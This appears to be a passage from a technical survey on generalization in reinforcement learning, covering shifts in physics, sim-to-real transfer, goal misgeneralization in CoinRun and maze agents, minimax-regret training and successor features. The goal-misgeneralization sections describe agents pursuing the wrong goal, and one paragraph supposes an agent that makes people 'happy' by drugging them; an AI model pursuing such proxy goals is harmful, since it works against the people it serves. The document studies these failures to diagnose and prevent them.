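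The study compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and A2C, with two methods designed for generalization, each of which is built on an ordinary algorithm. EPOpt is meant to produce a robust policy. After a warm-up, it trains on only the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch. RL² is meant to produce a policy that adapts. It feeds past actions and rewards to a recurrent network, which keeps its memory for two episodes in the same environment. Only the second episode counts in the test. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks. All of its results except those for RL² come from networks without memory.

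| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

The table supports a narrower claim than Packer and colleagues' conclusion that the ordinary algorithms generalize better than the specialized ones. EPOpt with PPO has the best interpolation score and beats plain PPO on all three measures, although A2C extrapolates best. The other three combinations often failed to learn even the default task, so their low scores reflect training problems and are weak evidence about generalization. The recurrent network may be part of the cause, since plain PPO with such a network scored only 27%, 41% and 22%.

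The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On CartPole, A2C succeeded in every interpolation episode and scored 94% on extrapolation. On Hopper, PPO fell from 86% on the default version to 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation. Some of that fall may have been unavoidable, because a robot with about half its usual motor power may be unable to hop 20 meters. Packer and colleagues also trained agents on the extreme version, and those agents' results could serve as a reference, but none of the three scores includes them.

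### What later tests confirmed and revised

Later experiments also found that training on a range of physical settings helps. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained PPO agents with default physics and tested them on 100 versions of each task, with two physical parameters scaled to between 0.1 and 3 times their usual values. On Hopper, these agents had an average return of 622, while agents trained on 26 varied versions, a practice called domain randomization, averaged 1,260. The agents trained with domain randomization also did better on the other three tasks.

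The advantage of ordinary algorithms over specialized ones has held up less well. The paper's own method trains the agent only in the default environment, but adjusts the reward until the policy scores well in 25 validation environments. It scored higher than domain randomization on Hopper, with 1,674, but lower on HalfCheetah, a running robot, with 3,992 against 4,956. The method also trains 60 candidate policies per round and keeps the one with the best validation score, and the paper acknowledges that this selection alone could account for part of the gain.

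In Packer's extreme version, every parameter lies outside the training range at once, so a low score doesn't show that an agent would fail after a single large change. The 2026 study scaled its two parameters up to 4.5 times their defaults. Agents still earned high returns on most tasks when only one parameter exceeded 3 times its default, but returns dropped sharply when both did.

### Three ways to cope

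Suppose a robot has to push a box exactly 1 meter, and the box moves a distance equal to the push divided by its weight. The box weighs either 1 or 3 units, and the robot can't see which.

- A compromise policy always pushes with a force of 2. The light box slides 2 meters and the heavy one 0.67 meters.
- A policy that knows the weight pushes with a force of 1 or 3 and is right both times.
- A policy with memory starts with a small push of 0.3. The light box moves 0.3 meters and the heavy one 0.1, so the robot can work out the weight and finish with a push of 0.7 or 2.7. It reaches the target in both cases but needs an extra push.

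EPOpt trains a policy that is a good compromise across different dynamics, while RL² trains a policy with memory. Domain randomization can produce either kind of policy, depending on whether the network can remember earlier steps.

*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) works out when a compromise policy, which doesn't know the context, is good enough. It does nearly as well as a policy that knows the context if progress in one context is also progress in the others, but it can be arbitrarily worse if progress in one context is a step backward in another. The proof concerns agents that must reach different places, but the paper also tests the idea on dynamics. The agent has to keep a number x close to zero, and its action a changes x at the rate c·a. A negative c reverses the effect of the action, like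 the reversed controls in the corridor. The policies were trained with c equal to −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested at 201 values between −10 and 10. The policy that didn't receive c generalized poorly, while policies that received it did much better.

### Does it help to be told the physics?

In theory, extra information can't lower the best attainable return, because a policy can ignore it, but in practice a network has to learn what to ignore.

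CARL, the benchmark with adjustable contexts, suits these experiments because 99% of its 145 adjustable features affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to swing up and balance a pendulum with default physics, then scaled one feature at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. Changing the range of starting angles and speeds made almost no difference to the agent's performance. Changing gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulator's time step often lowered performance sharply, though some of these settings may be hard for any agent.

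Benjamins and colleagues accounted for differences in difficulty between environments by comparing a general agent with specialists. On CartPole, they trained one agent on 64 pole lengths without telling it the length, and a separate specialist on each length. The general agent completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. Since it had trained on all of these lengths, the whole difference is a shortfall in training performance, which would not show up in the generalization gap.

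The obvious remedy is to add the physical parameters to the agent's input. On a walking task with varying viscosity, this made learning faster and more stable and raised the final return. On the pendulum with varying length, it made no clear difference on average, and agents without the parameters did far better at some lengths. On CartPole, it helped when pole length and the time between actions both varied, but agents without the parameters did much better when pole length and gravity both varied.

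Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancel out. This is plausible because a pole's fall depends on gravity divided by length, so raising both together hardly changes the motion. Cancellation would explain why the agent doesn't need information about length and gravity, but not why having it was harmful.

Beukman and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs can hurt performance. They varied only the pole length in CartPole and added irrelevant numbers to the context, all equal to 1 in training and 0 in testing. One such number had little effect, but with more of them, the performance of networks that simply append the context fell sharply. This is likely because a network can use a constant input as part of its normal calculation, and that part disappears when the input becomes 0. Their own design feeds the context to a separate network, which generates the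 weights of a small module inside the policy. It did clearly better with 100 irrelevant numbers than the networks that append the context did with 20, although inaccurate context values made it worse.

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, ran a fuller comparison with Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on episodes the model generates. They tried four arrangements:

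- The agent trains at the default setting only.
- It trains on 100 settings without being told the parameters.
- It trains on 100 settings with the parameters appended to its observation.
- It trains on 100 settings with a redesigned model, the cRSSM, which feeds the parameters directly into the model's predictions and into the policy.

The table gives their extrapolation scores. A score of 1 matches an expert trained at or near the test setting, and 0 matches a random policy.

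| Task and input | What varies | Default only | Not told | Appended | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, numbers | Pole length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CartPole, images | Pole length | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CartPole, images | Gravity | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker, numbers | Gravity | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Walker, numbers | Motor strength | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
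| Walker, numbers | Both | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Walker, images | Both | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Giving agents the parameters usually helped, and the cRSSM was usually the best way to use them. The clearest exception is the walking robot with numerical inputs when both gravity and motor strength lay outside the training range. Agents without the parameters scored 0.76 there and the cRSSM scored 0.68, although the cRSSM was ahead when only one of the two parameters changed.

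The CartPole rows suggest that an experiment meant to change only the dynamics can also change the observations. Agents with numerical inputs handled unfamiliar pole lengths almost perfectly, while agents with image inputs failed at most of them, although the physics was the same. Changes in gravity, which images don't show, caused little trouble even for agents with image inputs. The failures with pole length were therefore probably due to the unfamiliar look of a longer or shorter pole. An experimenter who had used only images would probably have attributed them to the dynamics.

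### Inferring the physics from recent steps

Outside a simulator, an agent seldom receives the friction of the floor as a number. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, extended Dreamer so that it estimates such parameters from its own experience. Their method, DALI, works as follows:

1. The agent practices in environments with different physical parameters, and the program records its observations and actions.
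2. An encoder network reads a window of recent steps and turns it into a short list of numbers, the context vector. In one analysis, the encoder read 50 steps and produced eight numbers.
3. A second network predicts the next observation from the current observation, the action and the context vector. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error. The same push moves a ball differently under different gravity, so good predictions require a vector that carries information about gravity.
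4. In one variant, an additional training term keeps the context vector consistent with Dreamer's own description of the current state.
5. Dreamer's model receives the context vector along with each observation, and the policy trains on episodes that the model generates.
6. In the test, all the weights stay fixed. The encoder keeps reading the latest steps, so the context vector changes as evidence arrives.

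Röder and colleagues tested DALI on the walking task and on a task in which the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. In the ball task, training covered gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 and string lengths from 0.15 to 0.45. The extrapolation tests used gravity as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6, and strings as short as 0.03 and as long as 0.6. The table compares DALI with Dreamer trained on the same range without being given the parameters, and with the better of two cRSSM versions that receive the true parameters.

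| Extrapolation test | Not told | Told | Inferred by DALI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, numbers | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball, images | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, numbers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

On the walking task with images, however, the agent that was told the parameters scored higher, 0.78 to DALI's 0.76. On the ball task, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 inside the training range, so testing only interpolation would have shown almost no difference between them. When one parameter was outside the range and the other inside, DALI scored 0.68 on the ball task with numerical inputs, nearly twice its score when both were outside.

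Surprisingly, the agent that estimates gravity does better than the agent given its true value. Röder and colleagues suggest that networks overfit to the true parameters they see in training. A gravity of 19.6 is an unfamiliar input for the agent given the true value, so its network may respond unpredictably. DALI's encoder may represent strong gravity with values it already used in training, which would give the policy a familiar input and lead to a roughly suitable action.

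To find out what the context vector contains, the researchers changed one of its eight numbers and had the model predict the ball's motion with no actions. The predicted ball swung as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger, which shows that the vector carries information about the dynamics and that the model's predictions depend on it. This experiment does not show whether the policy's good decisions also depend on that information. The researchers could test this by giving the policy a context vector from a different environment.

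### Training in only a few environments

These methods all need practice in many physical settings. Chapman and colleagues replace most of that practice with calculation. Suppose a simulated cart rolls to the 10-centimeter mark when friction is 1.0, and the equations of motion show that the distance shrinks by 4 centimeters per unit of friction. The program can then add an artificial sample in which friction is 1.1 and the cart stops at 9.6 centimeters. In general, if f is the function that gives the next state and R the reward, a recorded step with next state s′ and reward r becomes, for a change Δc in the context,

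s′ + (∂f/∂c) · Δc

r + (∂R/∂c) · Δc + (∂R/∂s′) · (∂f/∂c) · Δc

The second term of the reward covers any direct effect of the parameter, and the third covers the effect of ending up in a different state. Chapman and colleagues prove that if the dynamics and rewards are smooth and the discount factor is suitable, the resulting error in a policy's estimated value grows at most with the square of Δc, so doubling the distance from the training setting can quadruple the error.

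On a pendulum task, agents trained this way and agents that practiced in real neighboring settings both did better than agents trained only at the default, and the artificial samples sometimes worked better than the real ones. But these experiments don't isolate the dynamics. The pendulum's target angle depends on gravity, so changing gravity can also move the goal. The tests on simulated robots change the desired speed or direction, which changes the reward. The method also needs deterministic dynamics, known derivatives and an agent that receives the context, and a robot on an unknown surface may not meet any of these conditions.

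### When matched training loses

Experimenters usually train a reference policy in the test environment. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found many cases in which an agent trained this way did worse there than one trained in a different environment.

In one study, researchers built small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, 60 variations in all, and computed the complete table of transition probabilities for each. To create a noisy version, they added random numbers to the table and rescaled each row to sum to 1. They drew new numbers before every game from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The noise allowed moves that the ordinary rules forbid, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square.

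One group of agents trained with noise in the dynamics and another trained without it, then both took the same noisy tests. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the results are averages over 500 agents. On one Pac-Man layout, the agents trained without noise did better at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two exploration methods (p < 0.001 in each case). They did as well or better in Pong and Breakout. The result also held for more natural changes to the dynamics. In games with teleporting ghosts, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

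The effect isn't universal. On another Pac-Man layout, the agents trained with noise earned more reward. Bono and colleagues tried to explain this by comparing the state-action pairs each group had explored. Where the agents trained with noise did better, the two groups differed more in the pairs they had explored. Where the groups had explored mostly the same pairs, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. The difference in exploration correlated with the difference in reward, at 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. By the paper's definitions, these correlations should be negative, so one of the definitions is probably misprinted.

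By definition, no policy can beat the optimal policy in its own environment. The results are consistent with this because the agents trained with noise had not found that policy in 1,000 games. Noise can slow learning because the same action produces many different outcomes, whereas agents learn the basic skills quickly in a quiet environment. The main results also come from agents that store a separate value for every state and action, and Bono and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to deep reinforcement learning. With 500 agents per group, even a small difference can be highly statistically significant.

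A matched reference policy gives only a lower bound on the attainable return, as with the Amidar agent that learned poorly once enemies were removed. Packer and colleagues found that agents trained on varied physics sometimes did better on the default version than agents trained on that version. Experimenters should therefore train several reference policies, some in easier environments and some in more varied ones, and use the highest return among them. In games this small, dynamic programming could give a better reference, because it can compute the best possible return exactly for any one draw of the noise.

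### From simulation to physical robots

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so transferring a policy from one to the other always changes the dynamics. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) trained a recurrent policy entirely in simulation, varying the physical parameters between episodes, and then ran it on a real robot that pushes objects. Despite poor calibration, the policy performed about as well as it had in simulation and adapted when the contact between surfaces changed.

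Rapid Motor Adaptation, which *RMA* (2021) introduced for legged robots, uses a base policy to control walking and a separate adaptation module to estimate physical conditions. In simulation, the physical parameters are known and are compressed into a short vector, which the base policy learns to use. The adaptation module then learns to predict this vector from the robot's recent states. On the real robot, where the true parameters are unavailable, the base policy chooses an action 100 times a second using the module's latest estimate, which is updated 10 times a second. Unlike DALI, which learns its context vector from prediction errors alone, this method needs the true parameters during training.

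The module's estimates are never perfect, and a base policy trained with exact values may rely on them too much. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a final round of training in simulation, during which the base policy receives the estimates instead. With no further training in the real world, Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, then walked on foam, on slippery and rough ground, and while towing a load.

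Cassie had no camera in these trials, so the foam's unfamiliar appearance couldn't affect it. This rules out one kind of observation shift, but the real joint sensors may still have had errors that the simulated ones lacked. The real robot's motors, delays and weight also differ from the simulation, and all of these changed together with the ground. A successful walk shows that the whole system coped with the combined changes, but not which difference mattered or whether the adaptation module was responsible.

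It is also hard to tell from a field trial whether a surface lies outside the training range. Even if a simulator contains no foam, some of its friction and ground height settings may make the robot move much as it would on foam. Walking on a new type of terrain therefore doesn't necessarily require extrapolating to new dynamics.

Engineers can get closer to an answer by changing one thing at a time. They could alternate walks with and without a known weight on the same floor, then repeat both with the module's estimate frozen at its value for the unloaded robot. If the robot falls only when it carries the weight and the estimate is frozen, the weight caused the falls and updating the estimate prevented them.

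### How to test for a dynamics shift

Experimenters should first state how the agent gets information about the dynamics parameters. It may receive them as numbers, see them in the image, as with pole length, or have to infer them from its own movements. If the agent uses images, experimenters should repeat the test with numerical inputs to measure how much of the drop in performance comes from vision.

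Experiments should report separate scores for settings inside the training range, settings with one parameter outside it, and settings with several outside it. Each score should be compared with its own pair of reference policies, one that is given the parameters and one that has to discover them. When a physical change also alters the reward, as when a heavier robot receives a larger penalty for energy use, experiments should report success rates alongside returns.

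Agents that handle new dynamics differently can earn the same total return in an episode. Suppose a robot that knows its load earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps. A robot that has to work out its load might earn 0.2 per step for the first 50 steps and 1 per step afterward, for a total of 960. A robot with a compromise policy that earns 0.96 at every step also totals 960. A plot of the reward at each step distinguishes the two, because the adapting robot's curve starts low and rises while the other stays flat. The experimenter can also erase each robot's memory halfway through the episode. The adapting robot's reward should dip and recover, and the compromise policy's should not change.

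## Experiments that change the goal or the reward

Unlike new physics, which changes how an agent can reach its goal, a new reward changes which goal is worth reaching. Three different experiments are called tests on new goals. Suppose a flag always stood in cell 5 of the five-cell corridor during training, and the agent earned its reward by reaching the flag.

- In an *instructed-goal test*, the reward moves to cell 1 and the agent receives this information, for example as an extra input that reads "cell 1".
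- In a *hidden-goal test*, the reward moves to cell 1 but nothing in the observation shows it, so the agent has to find out by trying.
- In a *broken-cue test*, the agent still earns its reward by reaching the flag, but the flag now stands in cell 1. During training, "the right-hand end" and "the flag" were the same place, and now they aren't.

An agent that always goes right scores 0 in all three tests. With an instructed goal, this means it ignored the instruction. With a hidden goal, it may have done as well as any policy could, as in the earlier corridor where the goal was at the left end half of the time. The broken-cue result is the most informative about training, because the agent could see the flag and the reward rule had not changed, so it must have learned something other than "go to the flag".

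### The moved coin

The best-known broken-cue test comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels where the coin, worth a reward of 10, was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin on the way.

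Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues the wrong goal, whereas in a capability failure it does nothing useful. Both failures can occur in CoinRun. Their slides about the work show a capability failure that they caused by changing the contrast of the image.

The coin test changed only the layout, not the reward function, so it is an initial-state shift in the classification by Kirk and colleagues. That label doesn't show which goal the agent learned, because it also covers the Amidar agent, which failed through incompetence when it stood still in unfamiliar positions. The task didn't cause the coin agent's failure, since the coin is visible and "go to the coin" is the best policy in both the training and test levels.

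The researchers counted capability failures, episodes in which the agent died or got stuck, on the training levels. They counted goal misgeneralization, episodes in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, on the test levels. The two rates therefore don't show how often agents died or got stuck when the coin had moved.

An agent can also pick up a coin by accident because it lies on the agent's route. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by treating the coin as invisible. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin still influenced them slightly.

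Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show how misleading a success rate is without such a baseline. Their agent trained on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels and then collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes. In one recorded level, it jumped against the right-hand wall until time ran out, with the coin in view behind it.

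### How much variety in training prevents it

Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agents trained this way could find coins anywhere.

Other games need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. They enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, from one square up to size 16. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, by which point the corner was unreliable even in training.

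A similar failure occurs when the misleading cue is a useful step toward the goal. In one maze game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys are also easier to learn from, because the agent encounters them more often than it earns a reward.

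### Finding out which goal the agent learned

Going to the end of the level is consistent with at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by letting agents pass through the end wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

PPO also trains a second network output, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state and guides the training of the policy. The critic gave its highest values to states beside the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin had no detectable effect on its estimates. The policy had not learned to seek the coin either. It moved right, so an experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior at the permeable wall.

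Some tests have no correct answer because training did not determine which feature of the goal matters. After training mice to reach a yellow line, the same researchers offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The mice went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so they followed color over shape.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests this kind of choice on a much larger scale. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach a single object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. A single score per object for each agent was enough to predict the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

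In their mazes, shape usually mattered more than color, whereas color mattered more in the earlier test with the gem. That test used only one pair of objects, which can't show whether an agent prefers color or shape in general, because some colors and shapes attract agents more than others. In the mazes, crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest.

The agents' histories mattered too. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a weight, an object's value is the sum of its features' weights, and training on an object raises its weights until its value reaches a target. In the simplest case, with a target of 1 and all features equally easy to learn, the model works like this:

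| Weight of | After red cross | Then after black cross | After black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, a black cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is a cross. The second stage adds the other 0.5, divided between "black" and "cross". The weight for "red" persists although red is no longer rewarded, the weight for the repeated feature, "cross", grows, and "black" gains less weight because "cross" already has some. Brown and Young observed all three effects. In this example, the agent would even prefer a red ring to a black one, although its latest goal was black.

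In their full model, features can differ in how easily they gain weight, and training on one feature can affect another. They fitted it only to agents with one training stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. They trained each agent with one random seed and used one type of network, and the preference for shape may be specific to that type.

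### Objections to the term

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first line averages the probability of the path over agents that pursue different rewards R, weighted by how plausible each reward is beforehand, and the second averages it over policies d that pursue no particular goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first line than under the second. In a small gridworld, this test assigned a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 6.7% to a policy that got stuck after its starting position changed.

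The calculation is infeasible in large environments and requires a list of plausible goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves "low" reward undefined. A reference policy could provide a standard for it.

The blog post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* raises a more basic objection, that an agent can't misgeneralize a concept it never had. Our primate ancestors had desires that promoted genetic fitness in the surroundings where they evolved, but they had no concept of fitness for humans to misapply later by inventing condoms. Similarly, the CoinRun agent may never have represented the coin as its goal.

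One reply to the post is that "generalization" only describes what an agent does in new situations, and "mis" expresses the programmer's judgment of it. Another commenter applies the term to the "behavioral goal", a goal that predicts what the system does. "Get the coin" and "go right" predict the agent's behavior equally well in training, but only "go right" predicts it in the test. This reading suits the experiments because they measure behavior and don't depend on any assumption about what the network represents.

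The post also raises the concern that the term is too broad because it includes an agent that makes people "happy" by drugging them. A commenter who helped write the original paper would exclude that case. If drugging people still earns a high reward, the designer specified the reward badly and the agent has done well by it. In the coin test, by contrast, the agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with.

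The boundary between a wrong goal and incompetence is less clear. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent needs skill to judge whether it can reach a target. If an agent skips a coin because it wrongly predicts that it can't get there, an observer may mistake this prediction error for a wrong goal.

The distinction is still useful because the remedies can conflict. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased model of the reward. Improving the environment model makes the agent more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

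### Training on the worst case

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why training can leave a wrong goal in place even when a few levels expose it. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese lies away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the optimal average return, it may produce this mouse. In a test where the cheese is always away from the corner, the same mouse can lose nearly all of the possible return.

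Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the largest regret on any level instead of the average loss. Regret is the shortfall defined earlier, measured on each level. The corner-seeking mouse may have a regret close to 1 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those mazes are. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its return on any mixture of levels is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level.

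In practice, the training program has to find the high-regret levels. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them, and another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. The researchers tested both in three maze games. Ordinary training succeeded only when revealing levels made up about 10% of the training set in two games and 1% in the third. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%.

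The difficulty is estimating the best possible return. When the researchers computed it exactly, ACCEL generalized well in all three games at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to one level in 100,000. When they estimated it as the highest return so far on each level, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely get a high return in that game, so the estimated regret can be low even on a level where they fail badly.

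Replay also can't help if the cheese is in the corner in every training level. In that case, ACCEL could succeed only when its edits were able to move the cheese. Any method that creates new levels this way also needs a reward that is correct on them.

Armstrong and colleagues use no new reward labels. Their program compares unlabeled images from 50 test levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, then proposes two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person picks one, and the agent trains on the test levels with that reward. This agent collected 71.70% of the coins, while an agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. The results are not zero-shot because these agents train in the test environment. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the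 results.

Researchers can sometimes detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal before they test it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which a person can read. In the training gridworld, the goal was always in the top right corner. The researchers detected the misgeneralization by reading the tree and fixed it by training with random goal positions.

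### Giving the agent a new goal

An instructed-goal test changes the correct behavior. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) gives the example of a thermostat controller that is trained with a target of 22°C and then given a target of 18°C.

The simplest design is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which receives a goal state g as well as the current state s. It can learn to reach many goals from the same experience through *hindsight relabeling*. Suppose the corridor agent sets out for cell 5 but ends in cell 2. The program can relabel this failed episode as a success for cell 2 and learn from it. A single goal state can't express some tasks, such as "reach cell 5, but avoid cell 2 if possible", which assigns different amounts of reward to different cells.

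*Successor features* handle such mixtures. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of known features:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The features φ describe what happened in the step, and the weights w define the task. Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. With the discounting used for the corridor, where the first move already counts for γ,

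Q^π(s, a) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w

where the subscripts now number the steps. The weights come out of the sum because they are the same at every step. What remains, ψ, is the discounted total of each feature that the policy will collect. It depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the reward. If the reward changes, the agent multiplies its stored ψ by the new w and gets the value of its old policy without any new experience.

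In the corridor where both ends stop the episode, let φ₁ be 1 when the agent enters cell 5 and φ₂ be 1 when it enters cell 1. The agent has learned the policy "always right" for the weights (1, 0) and "always left" for (0, 1). The table gives the successor features from cell 3 and the values under two new rewards.

| First move, then policy | ψ, right end | ψ, left end | Value for w = (0.5, 1) | Value for w = (−1, −1) |
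|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then always right | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | −0.81 |
| Left, then always right | 0.656 | 0 | 0.328 | −0.656 |
| Left, then always left | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Right, then always left | 0 | 0.656 | 0.656 | −0.656 |

Barreto and colleagues combine the old policies through *generalized policy improvement*. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies. For the weights (0.5, 1), it goes left and earns 0.81, the best possible return.

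With (−1, −1), both ends carry a penalty, and either old policy would earn −0.81. In cell 3 the two moves are equally good. If the agent steps to cell 4, going right from there has a value of −0.9 and going left has a value of −0.729, so it turns back. The same happens in cell 2. The agent therefore moves back and forth around the middle forever and earns 0, which is again the best possible return, although neither old policy behaves this way.

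### Where successor features break down

The method needs a useful old policy. If the agent knows only "always right", then for the weights (0, 1) every value is zero, and it has no reason to go left. Barreto and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · distance to the nearest known task + ε)

where φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector, the distance is between weight vectors, and ε is the error in the estimated values. From (1, 0) to (0, 1) the distance is about 1.41, so the bound is 28, though no policy can lose more than 0.81 here. For a nearby task at a distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.2. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise concludes that a transferable representation should not depend on the old task's optimal policy, as ψ does.

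The features must also be able to express the new reward. If the agent earns a reward for each return to cell 3, no weights can express it, because neither feature records visits to cell 3. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee is possible even for rewards that the features can't express exactly.

Finally, the dynamics must stay the same. If the controls are reversed and the weights are (1, 0), the stored ψ still associates the "right" button with cell 5, so the agent presses it and walks to cell 1. In *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021) relax this requirement by treating the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones.

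Barreto and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm with 12 target positions, 4 of them used in training. As the agent learned those 4, its performance on the other 8 also improved. But the designers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it already had what it needed to represent the test goals. The experiment shows that an agent can combine old policies to reach new targets, but not that it can discover the right features for goals nobody anticipated.

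### One model for many rewards

Recent methods learn the features too. In this field, "zero-shot reinforcement learning" usually means that an agent explores without any reward and must produce a good policy as soon as someone specifies one. A typical method works as follows:

1. The program records steps in the environment without rewards.
2. It learns features, along with a policy for each of many randomly chosen weight vectors.
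3. At test time, someone labels a small number of states with their rewards.
4. The program finds the weights that best fit these labels by linear regression, and the agent follows the policy for those weights.

In the corridor, labeling cell 5 with 0.5 and cell 1 with 1 would recover the weights (0.5, 1). The labels give the agent its goal by example, so this is still an instructed-goal test.

The most prominent version, the forward-backward representation, learns to predict how often the agent will visit each state in the future. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this representation can in theory represent any reward, while ordinary successor features are limited to the features chosen beforehand. In practice, however, a model has a limited number of features, and *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes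 that regression reconstructs a reward exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Objectives that aren't a sum of rewards over steps, such as covering every room evenly, need further changes. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) proposes adding randomness to the policies.

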